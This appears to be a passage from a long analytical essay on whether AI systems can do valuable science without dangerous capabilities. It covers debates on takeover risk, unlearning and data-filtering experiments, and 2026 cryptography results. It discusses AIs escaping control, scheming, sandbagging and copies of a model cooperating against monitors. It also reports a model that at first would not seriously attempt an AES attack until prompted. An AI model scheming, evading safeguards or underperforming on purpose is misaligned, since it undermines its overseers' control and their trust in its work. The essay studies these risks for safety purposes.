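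| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would have left White losing. Players have long known about provoking a weakness, but the grandmaster had not seen how to combine it with a queen sacrifice made for long-term advantage.

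Schut and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. Four players are too few to establish much, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. The concept puzzles taught the earlier version of AlphaZero better than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The researchers did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, who might have improved after studying any good selection of AlphaZero's play.

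### How far chess supports the general claim

The study shows that people can learn from a program that can't explain itself, and that its internal activity can help them decide what to study. The researchers used AlphaZero's internal activity to select moves, and the grandmasters learned from those moves rather than from the activity directly. This was safe because AlphaZero had no reason to mislead anyone. A model with its own goals might produce examples that teach people something false.

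People can also check a chess idea by playing it out against strong opponents or programs, while an idea found inside a model of the human body might need years of trials. And the researchers could not fully describe the concepts in words. A grandmaster can use a pattern without being able to describe it, but an engineer building a new kind of reactor needs to know why it will work.

AlphaZero could also use everything it discovered, and was harmless only because its discoveries were about chess. Knowledge of chemistry or computer security could be used to cause harm. The study supports Olah's hope that people can find new ideas inside a model, but it doesn't show that a model with important ideas about the real world would be as harmless as AlphaZero.

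### The case against separation

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI able to do hard, new science would probably be dangerous. They had in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, which would take many people several years. Their argument has four main premises:

- Such work involves obstacles that nobody can foresee, so the AI has to keep steering towards an outcome whatever gets in its way.
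- The AI has to learn new facts and skills as it works, so its abilities will change after its developers have tested it.
- Training that rewards good behaviour does not determine which outcomes the AI will pursue in new situations.
- People cannot supervise years of novel work closely enough to prevent every harmful action and still get research done much faster than they could do it themselves.

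They conclude that an AI built with current methods would probably pursue goals its developers did not intend and escape their control. They think developers are unlikely to get a safe AI scientist without fundamental advances, though they don't think one is impossible in principle.

The argument needs each of its premises. An AI that steers reliably towards an outcome could be very helpful if it had the right goal, and one with the wrong goal could do little harm if people could check everything it did. Bengio and colleagues reject the claim that the AI has to do the steering. In their plan, the system would estimate probabilities and people would decide what to do next. Gillen and Barnett would probably object that this is too slow, because people would have to make every decision in a project that might require millions.

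A system could also steer towards outcomes only in a restricted setting. One reader compared science to chess and suggested that developers could select an AI's outputs for scientific value without considering their effects on the world. One of the report's two authors replied that it would be extremely hard to keep a capable AI's aims inside such a setting. Even an AI that wanted only to run certain calculations would have a reason to get more computers.

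### Does science require the skills for taking over?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated much the same question in September 2021. Ngo argued that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less able than they are to pursue goals in it. Evolution selected human brains for surviving and competing with other humans, and barely for doing science. He therefore expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

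He imagined an AI that learned to carry out experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because nothing in its training had required a longer memory. In his view, an AI could make important discoveries without being able to pursue outcomes over long periods, because people could manage the project while the AI did the hardest parts.

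Yudkowsky replied that people tend to underestimate how much different skills have in common. An AI trained to drive only red cars will be very nearly able to drive blue ones. Early humans evolved by making stone tools and outwitting one another, and humans later used the same kind of brain to design nuclear power stations. Training an AI to solve hard scientific problems might likewise produce a general ability to find actions that work, including actions against its developers.

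He also doubted that training on short tasks would reliably keep an AI's attention span short. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 text fragments but could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension, but said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming an agent, because the proofs need not refer to anything in the real world. He considered it more dangerous for an AI to analyse data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run, because it would have to model the world. He considered designing experiments more dangerous still, because that means planning actions for their consequences.

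Yudkowsky also said that he would not be surprised if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before any catastrophe, so the proof found with AI in November 2026 is compatible with his view as well as Ngo's. It fits less well with the view of Gillen and Barnett, who had listed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the kind of science they meant. But it provides little evidence about AIs that would have to experiment on cells or build machines.

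### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

Ngo also suggested an AI that would write plans for people to read but would not carry them out itself. It would reason about how to achieve a goal without trying to achieve it.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that could not use its own discoveries might be somewhat less dangerous, but not by much. Suppose the AI designs microscopic machines and expresses the design as DNA sequences. A laboratory that receives the sequences will make the same thing whether the AI sends them itself or a person who can't understand them types them into an email. The danger is in the plan, and one extra line of code could send it straight to the laboratory anyway.

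Ngo then asked whether developers could train the AI to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI capable of designing such machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Ngo also suggested allowing only short, general plans, which would leave less room for hidden harm. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that told Ngo to go and save the world. A useful plan has to contain something that people could not easily have worked out, and harm could hide in that part.

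In a later discussion, published by MIRI as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the sphere-collecting experiment, agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require the kind of reasoning that worried Yudkowsky. But he thought that if people carried out the plans, a plan could cause human extinction only if it were so complicated that they did not realise where it was leading. An AI that only wrote plans would therefore, in his view, have to be more intelligent to be dangerous than one that also carried them out, perhaps by enough that people could use it to make the world safer first.

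Shah replies that even a plan powerful enough to matter can be more or less dangerous depending on who carries it out. This is more convincing for some kinds of plan than others. If an AI recommends testing three existing drugs against a disease, doctors can look up what each drug does before they give it to anyone. But if it supplies the DNA sequence of a new organism, they may be unable to tell what the organism will do. The same discovery might also come in either form, and developers could ask for the one that is easier to check, though they would lose some speed or quality.

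Shah also pointed out that powerful reasoning is frightening only if the AI uses it for a bad goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance an AI would end up with a good enough goal even if developers put little effort into alignment. Gillen and Barnett later argued the opposite in their premise about training. If Shah is right, an AI could be fully able to act on its discoveries but not use them against anyone.

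### Asking for a concrete example

Yudkowsky complained that people can make almost any proposal sound both powerful and safe by keeping it abstract. Supporters of an "AI that helps humans" may imagine it designing microscopic machines when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He asked Shah what a safe, narrow AI would do to help with alignment research.

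In Shah's examples, an AI could label each part of another model's network with a name or description that people would understand. It could also rewrite the network as a readable computer program, or search for inputs that would make the model behave badly so that developers could train against them. These tasks require detailed knowledge of how a network's activity relates to human ideas, but Shah thought an AI could have that knowledge without being very general or good at pursuing goals.

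Yudkowsky doubted that these assistants would be enough, but he did not object that they would be too dangerous. He argued that better tools for inspecting a model might give developers stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, but they would still not know how to make it stop. Shah answered that one way to change the model would be to train it on the inputs his assistants found. He agreed that such assistants were different from an AI advanced enough to replace current methods with something much easier to understand.

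By this point they disagreed about how hard alignment is, and so about how much help developers need, but no longer about whether a narrow AI could help safely. If modest help is enough, developers may be able to get it from systems with little capability they could use for their own goals. But Shah's examples don't show that a safe system could provide ideas far beyond human reach, if developers need those.

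### Could an AI solve alignment but not rebel?

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discussed this problem with a critic of AI companies' plans. They considered AIs better than the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people can do on a computer. The critic argued that any AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to wonder why it should do so.

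The reasoning is that human instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, so an AI has to work out how to balance different aims. An AI that can do this well for its instructions can probably do it for its own motives too. If it also does the equivalent of years of research on what AIs want and why, it is very unlikely to miss a conflict between its own goals and its developers' goals. By then it might be capable enough to take over.

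There might be a narrow range of capability in which an AI could solve alignment but could not defeat humanity or design a successor that could. The critic doubted that this range exists. Even if it does, developers would have trouble aiming for it, and companies competing to build better systems would probably go straight past it.

Greenblatt accepted much of this. He did not think that AIs too weak to rebel could take over all safety research, though he thought people might get a good deal of useful work from them under careful supervision. He also did not expect the stronger AIs to remain ignorant of their own motives. But he denied that they would have to be misaligned. He argued that aligning an AI just capable enough to take over research from people might be much easier than aligning a wildly superhuman one, and that the first AI could then work on aligning the second.

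Greenblatt wanted the AI to avoid scheming against people and to robustly pursue what they intended while it did safety research and managed the situation, but its values would not have to match humanity's completely. He thought it reasonably likely that AIs at this level would not scheme even without a major advance in alignment, and that weaker AIs could help improve the odds.

The critic replied that nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, specific goals, and that partial progress on alignment would do little to make more capable systems safe. Another commenter compared the work to digging. If the ground is all sand, many AI workers with shovels can finish the job, but if there is bedrock underneath, no amount of shovelling will get through it.

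Anthropic's mixed results on how far alignment training generalizes don't settle this dispute, because none of them comes from an AI that could take over all safety research.

Unlike Ngo's answer, Greenblatt's does not depend on separating the ability to make discoveries from the ability to use them. His AIs would have both abilities, and people would rely entirely on the AIs' motives, including in open-ended research whose results are hard to check.

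## Can training give a model helpful knowledge without dangerous knowledge?

Developers who don't want to rely on an AI's motives could try to control what it learns. They could remove dangerous knowledge, which would leave the AI less able to pursue its own goals but still able to do most of the work people want from it. They could also teach it skills that help with safety research but give the AI little it could use against anyone.

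### Limits that hold in every context

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that "capability control", their term for setting hard limits on an AI, should be a separate goal from alignment. An aligned model has to consider the context of a request, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as teaching material. Capability control is meant to set limits that no context can change. One such limit would prevent the model from explaining in detail how to make a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user gave.

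Developers can limit what a model knows through its training data or its parameters. They can also impose limits through the system around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, but these don't change what the model knows.

Developers can try to keep a model from learning an unwanted ability by leaving out the training texts that would teach it. They have to find nearly all of these texts, because models can learn from small amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, picked up some basic French from phrases in English documents. If the model still learns the ability, the developers may have to change the data and train the model again at great expense.

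Changing the parameters of a finished model is cheaper, and developers need only some examples of what they want to remove. But this may suppress the ability without removing it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens still knows the answers and could use them for its own goals. Siddiqui and colleagues say that filtering data and "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training, at least have the potential to actually remove knowledge. But they also cite evidence that unlearned knowledge can leave traces and come back.

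### Shared knowledge and harmless pieces

Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people also need it for good purposes. Vaccine researchers have to understand viruses. To repair a flaw properly, the hypothetical security model has to understand what an attacker could do with it, so removing its knowledge of attacks would make it worse at its job.

The filters in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) show how much useful material a cautious developer might lose when trying to make a model ignorant of biology. A weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. The strict filter is less likely to miss biology in neighbouring subjects, but it also removes much that is unrelated to biology.

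The researchers instead set aside some of the model's parameters for biology during training, so that developers could remove them later. Biology texts that weren't labeled as biology still mostly changed those parameters. The method removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when the labels contained errors. Developers still have to decide which knowledge to remove, and removing biology by either method would make the model less useful to a vaccine researcher.

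Another obstacle is that a model may be able to combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. For example, a server might have two minor flaws. One lets any user open a file if they know its exact name, but the names are long and random. The other lets any user list all the names. Together, the flaws let any user read every file on the server. A model that had never seen a description of this attack could still work it out from two ordinary bug reports.

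For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues don't expect any change to a model's data or parameters to guarantee that a dangerous ability stays absent. They recommend that the system around the model block harmful outputs the model has pieced together from safe knowledge.

They also answer the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in large models is too interconnected. They argue that even imperfect removal makes an ability more expensive to recover, which would stop most attackers because few have unlimited money and computing power. This argument applies better to human misuse than to a misaligned AI, because an AI capable enough to threaten a takeover would also be unusually good at filling gaps in its knowledge by reasoning.

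### Training a model without the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion fragments of text. They wanted models that knew little about the biology most relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. For safety, they measured the models' knowledge of this biology by testing them on related material that was not itself dangerous.

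They made a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used a small AI model to check flagged documents in the final stage and kept those the model classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

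The standard test can overstate what a model knows. Each question has four answers, so guessing at random scores 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They showed no overall loss in other subjects.

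The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million fragments of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant to relearning it throughout. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted topics.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Did filtering hold? | Did circuit breaking hold? |
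|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the unwanted biology | Yes, for up to 10,000 steps | No, it failed much sooner |
| Retraining on Wikipedia text | Yes | No |
| Giving the model a document with the answer | No | Yes |
| Retraining and giving it a document | No | No |

Combining the two defences made the models more resistant to several attacks, but the models still failed when the researchers both retrained them and gave them a document.

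The retraining used only about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training. Under OpenAI's definition of capability, discussed earlier, a model has an ability if a small amount of fine-tuning brings it out. Judged by this retraining, the filtered models lacked the knowledge. A model hiding an ability would usually recover it much faster. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The biology documents they used came from a project whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

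The results with documents matter more for a misaligned AI, which normally can't retrain itself but may be able to read documents. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Although the filtered models lacked the facts, they did well when they could read the relevant summary.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep control of a model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted person is using it. A vaccine researcher would get an informed assistant, but the model would have much less of this knowledge in its other work. This would reduce what the model could use for its own goals without giving up all the useful work. The approach would fail if the model could search the internet for the papers left out of its training, or save material from the database in notes it could read later.

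### Filtering a few words at a time

A document about farming may contain one useful sentence about disease, and a filter that removes whole documents must keep both or remove both. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual fragments of text. They wanted models to know biology but not medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

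A small AI model labelled each fragment of the training text as medical or not. In one version, the model being trained could read the medical fragments but didn't learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering was more effective for larger models.

At the largest size, the strict version predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". They scored slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in more distant subjects.

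Retraining could still restore the filtered models' medical ability, but it took 13 times as much text as it did for a model of the same size that had unlearned medicine after training. The filtered models could also still recognise medical questions, so the researchers could train them to refuse to answer. This is reassuring because developers might otherwise have to teach a model dangerous material so that it can recognise what to refuse.

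Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter detects text containing medical knowledge, although they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Some texts may make a model better at a subject without containing any obvious knowledge of it. Detective stories, for example, might help a model learn to diagnose patients because both involve reasoning from clues.

### Erasing a skill afterwards

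Developers may discover a dangerous ability only when they test a finished model. Drew Proud and Nick Fram of the AI company Reflection tried to remove several kinds of knowledge and skill at this stage, including the ability to write programs in the language Perl, a harmless example of a practical skill. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), they report that no method they tried could at once remove its target, resist attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact.

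The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, for the Perl experiments. One unlearning method, RMU, trains the model so that Perl code produces meaningless internal activity while other text produces the same activity as before. The researchers ran the programs the model wrote to test whether they worked, and checked that its success rates in Python and Bash fell by less than 10 percentage points.

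When the researchers edited all 36 layers, the model's Perl skill declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of working programs fell from 94 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 367 of the unlearning, then to 11 per cent six steps later. This sudden fall makes it hard to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the model's Bash skill suffered too much before its Perl skill had fallen far enough. The researchers then added Bash to the material the model was meant to preserve, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

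Editing a single layer did much less damage to other abilities. All five of these runs removed at least half of the Perl skill without exceeding the limits on that damage. But after training on only eight examples, every model recovered at least half of what it had lost. A model whose success rate had fallen from 94 to 41 per cent, for example, would return to at least about 67 per cent. The edit had mostly hidden the skill, much as the password had in the experiments on sandbagging.

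Factual knowledge could also survive in a form that an ordinary test would miss. After some edits, models became much worse at choosing the right ending for a statement about geography. The researchers then asked about each possible answer separately and compared how strongly the model favoured "yes". This comparison identified the true answer every time, even though these edits had exceeded the researchers' limit on damage to other abilities.

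Even saving a model can undo some unlearning. Developers usually store each parameter with less precision than they use in training, so a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent may round back to the old value. Proud and Fram found that gentle unlearning had much smaller effects in saved copies than in the models during training, although differences in how they ran the copies may also have contributed.

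They also tried four ways of finding the parameters or features responsible for a piece of knowledge before removing it. None clearly worked better than less targeted editing. Their models were small and the knowledge they tried to remove was harmless, but a single programming language should be easier to remove than most dangerous skills.

### From weapons knowledge to takeover skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has been less successful at changing a model's general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, possibly because the models had learned less about what to resist. Removing descriptions of deception might therefore not make a model honest.

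A takeover would require broad skills such as planning, persuasion and an understanding of how organisations work. Models can learn these from history books, novels, business emails and computer code. Developers also want models to have these skills, since assistants need to plan and to explain proposals persuasively. Filtering the training data strictly enough to remove them would probably leave the model unfit for ordinary work.

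The Perl experiments are closer to this problem than the biology ones because their goal was to remove the ability to do something, and broad edits often damaged a related programming language. Planning is useful in far more tasks than Perl, so it should be even harder to isolate. Filtering might work better than unlearning, as it did for medicine, but none of these experiments involved removing anything as general as planning.

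Removing facts could still make a takeover harder. An AI that had never read about designing pathogens would have to look up the information or run experiments, and its developers might notice. They could also leave descriptions of their own monitoring methods out of its training data. These measures would delay an AI less if its job was to make discoveries, because it would have the tools to fill in what was missing and a good excuse for using them.

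Proud and Fram plan to try disrupting the links between the steps of a dangerous procedure instead of removing every fact it uses, which might preserve more dual-use knowledge. In the example of the two flaws, the model would still understand each flaw but fail to put them together. That would also make it less useful to a security company, which wants to know when two minor flaws add up to a serious one.

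### Adding skills for safety research

Because removing the broad skills is so difficult, some researchers hope instead to add skills that are especially useful for safety. AI training works best when people or programs can check the answers. But neither can check the answers to many safety questions, including how to govern advanced AI and what it would mean for an AI to have good values.

Researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic use "conceptual reasoning" to mean reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and people must rely mostly on argument. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) suggest that selectively improving this skill could let AIs help reduce the risks from AI sooner, relative to when they become dangerous. Others want AIs with better strategic judgement, partly to help people decide whether to pause AI development.

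The plan provoked a public dispute in 2026. Critics argue that the same weaknesses in today's models hold back both safety research and AI research in general. The models are often poor at messy conceptual problems and unreliable when there is no answer to check against. An AI that improved in these areas would probably also get better at inventing training methods or deciding which experiments to run.

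Improvements in AI have spread unexpectedly before. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped inspire the methods behind later reasoning models. A technique that improved models' philosophical reasoning might likewise work for almost anything, and AI companies would quickly use it.

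Faster progress would also leave less time for work that can't be hurried. Imagine that making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research, and that large teams can share 900 of them. The other 100 are four projects that each take one person 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Better AI assistants might help the large teams finish in half the time. But if the assistants also brought dangerous AI forward from year 26 to year 24, the four projects would finish a year too late.

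AI assistants might speed up the slow projects too. The critics accept that this could recover some of the lost time, but not in every kind of work. For example, campaigners trying to persuade a legislature to pass a law might gain little from slightly better AI six months early.

### Is skill or trust in shorter supply?

People would need to trust an AI before handing safety research over to it, however good it was at philosophy. The critics expect trust to be harder to get than skill. Models already tell users what they want to hear and sometimes depart from the behaviour their developers intended. As models become more capable, they will probably get better at conceptual research anyway, but there is less reason to think they will become more trustworthy. And since people can't easily check conceptual research, they would have to rely heavily on the AI's honesty.

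The main reply is that current models are aligned enough for extra skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with safety experiments than Opus 4.1, for example, and better conceptual reasoning could similarly help with other kinds of safety research. This reply is convincing for work that people still supervise, but weaker if they hand the work over entirely, because a more skilful AI could also produce more convincing false arguments.

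The two sides may therefore be thinking of different uses. A researcher who wants an assistant to criticise a draft can ignore its bad suggestions, but a company that lets an AI decide whether its successor is safe has to trust the answer. Better reasoning would not help if the AI had a reason to mislead the company.

### Does philosophy help with anything else?

Supporters of the plan also doubt that philosophical skill overlaps much with the skills companies train on checkable tasks. They compare teaching a model philosophy to teaching it Ainu, a rare language. An Ainu speaker could create material that made a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu but hardly any better at debating in English. Some philosophical questions, such as what people ought to value, also don't lead to predictions that would help an AI design a better algorithm.

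Philosophy and AI research may both need creativity, but the supporters think companies can already train more creative AI researchers by using mathematics and programming instead of philosophy. A model can make a billion attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program can pick out the one that contains a clever new solution. Nobody could reliably find the one good idea among a billion attempts at philosophy, so training might reward confusion instead.

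Companies are also spending huge sums on programming and AI research, so a small philosophy project would probably add little to progress in either. The critics object that if conceptual reasoning can still be improved easily, and it overlaps with AI research, then some easy improvements in AI research should remain too. The supporters reply that the overlap is not large. They also propose to make training examples and tests for philosophy, which should be harder to reuse elsewhere than a new training method.

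The AI company Conjecture made similar arguments before this dispute. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) rejects the idea that speeding up AI does little harm if others would soon make the same advances, and asks for much stronger evidence before safety researchers deliberately speed up AI. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, challenges the related assumption that experts at AI companies have already thought of anything an outsider might say. A complicated problem can have so many possible approaches that even experts miss some.

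### The skills nobody else is training

The supporters are more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but are far from anything companies are trying to improve. Their example is finding weaknesses in the safeguards developers use to control an AI. Because few people train models to do this, even a small project could make a large difference.

Suppose companies are on course to raise a model's score in AI research by 50 points over the next year, and its score at finding weaknesses in safeguards by 2 points. A new set of training examples that adds 1 point to both would increase the year's progress in AI research by 2 per cent and progress in finding weaknesses in safeguards by 50 per cent. Comparing side effects with the progress expected anyway makes a philosophy project look harmless for AI research, but it makes this gain against safeguards look worse.

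Some safety research is very close to these skills. A model needs to understand how safeguards fail to improve them. One of the tests Cooper and colleagues describe covers how an AI should act when dealing with near-copies of itself. Better reasoning about this might help AIs avoid destructive conflicts, but it might also help copies of a misaligned model cooperate against the people monitoring them.

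williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, takes this concern further and argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AIs safe. On this view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, but they don't reason well enough about such questions to turn this into consistent scheming. Improving this kind of reasoning could make them scheme sooner, before people had got as much help as possible from AIs with narrower skills. Supporters of the plan recognise the danger but expect safety research to gain more than scheming does.

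williawa agrees with the supporters on one important point, which is that conceptual reasoning is largely separate from general ability. This makes it possible for conceptual reasoning to lag behind, and so for the lag to protect people. The critics who talk about shared bottlenecks think the skill is hard to separate at all. If they are right, ordinary AI progress will remove the protection anyway.

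### What would settle the dispute?

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a starting point. It gives 60 per cent of its weight to how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of human experts. Another 20 per cent depends on whether the model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should never give a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being true. The last 20 per cent comes from questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice.

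Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85 on the part about arguments, because the experts' ratings are imperfect. The highest realistic total is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, at 73.6. Claude Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other tests but not on this one, which suggests that conceptual reasoning is at least partly separate from other abilities. But the best models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024, along with their abilities in general.

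In a more direct test, researchers could train two identical models, one on philosophy and the other on the same amount of unrelated material, then compare them on conceptual reasoning, AI research and finding weaknesses in safeguards. If AI research improved about as much as conceptual reasoning, the critics would be right about shared bottlenecks. If only conceptual reasoning improved, the supporters would have a good example of a separate skill. The critics have said that such an example would change their minds, provided the technique could not be easily reused for other skills. Researchers would need to repeat the test on larger models, where training one skill might improve others more.

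They would also have to find out whether the training had added an ability or brought out one the model already had. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' existing ability to evaluate conceptual arguments. Such training might raise aligned capability without adding much to own-use capability, because the model could already use the skill for its own goals.

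Researchers could test williawa's argument by repeating the comparison with models deliberately made slightly misaligned, to see whether training in philosophy led to more scheming. If the model trained in philosophy schemed less often in the test, the result would be hard to interpret, because its better reasoning might have helped it detect that it was being watched.

Finally, supporters need to show that a better score leads to better safety research. The index measures how well models judge other people's arguments, but a useful researcher also has to come up with new ones. Safety teams could record why they reject their AI systems' work. Better reasoning would help if most of the rejected work is poor. But if much of it looks good and the teams don't trust it enough to use it, the critics are probably right that trust is scarcer than good reasoning.

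## What do the AI systems of 2026 show?

The AI systems of 2026 allow a rough comparison between work that people can check and work that they can't. If checking largely decides how much developers gain, results should be most dependable on problems where a computer can confirm the answer, and least dependable on open-ended work that only an expert can judge. The comparison is rough because nobody designed it as an experiment, the cases involve different models, and companies choose which successes to publish.

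### A puzzle with a short answer

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages. A number called a seed determines part of each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a weakness that only it knew about. The best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joking sentence about a pay rise and then forgotten the wording.

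In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning this story. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes, as Faridi reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting point from a computer's clock, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains.

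Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own program to test it. The program starts the generator at a given second, tries each run of 20 bytes as a seed, and rejects any that don't produce a valid curve. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that if the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for a curve called P-256. A seed is 160 binary digits long, so even a search through every second of two years would have almost no chance of matching one by accident.

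The answer also weakens the suspicion of a backdoor. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The most worrying method cryptographers had proposed for hiding a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. However, the procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why half were passed over.

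Few open questions are as convenient as this one. People got the answer, a way to check it and nearly all of the understanding behind it, since any programmer can follow the procedure. Knowing where the seeds came from also doesn't help anyone attack the curves, so an AI with its own goals would have had little reason to keep their origin secret.

### Attacks that people can run

HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

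Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, but not whether anyone could find one. One copy of Claude considered the crucial idea but rejected it too early. A second copy found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a practice target for researchers and is not proposed for real use (The Hacker News, 2026). The sizes that are proposed remain impractical to break. Because the attack can be run from start to finish, people can confirm that it recovers a key without following all the mathematics.

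Claude's other main result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic. One version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weaker variants with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin it has. Claude made the best attack of its type on a seven-round variant between 200 and 800 times faster. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so researchers had to check the argument instead.

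Claude took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning the subject and preparing the paper, so experts would probably have been faster. Anthropic reports much more confidence in a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA. That attack recovers a key on a desktop computer in under an hour, and anyone can test it by choosing a key at random. The amount of human work needed to trust a result thus varied greatly, even for the same model in the same field.

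The AES result almost didn't happen because Claude at first would not work seriously on the problem. It thought an improvement was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to think this and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next few days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, most of which encouraged Claude to aim higher.

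A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the model couldn't do this. There is no sign that Claude was hiding anything. It may have learned from human writing that AES is very hard to attack. As with Codex and the buggy examples, a better prompt was enough to recover the ability, so it counts towards Claude's aligned capability. But the researcher had to suspect the ability was there before it made sense to keep asking.

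### What a proof checker confirms

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Roughly one problem in eleven therefore led to a published result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

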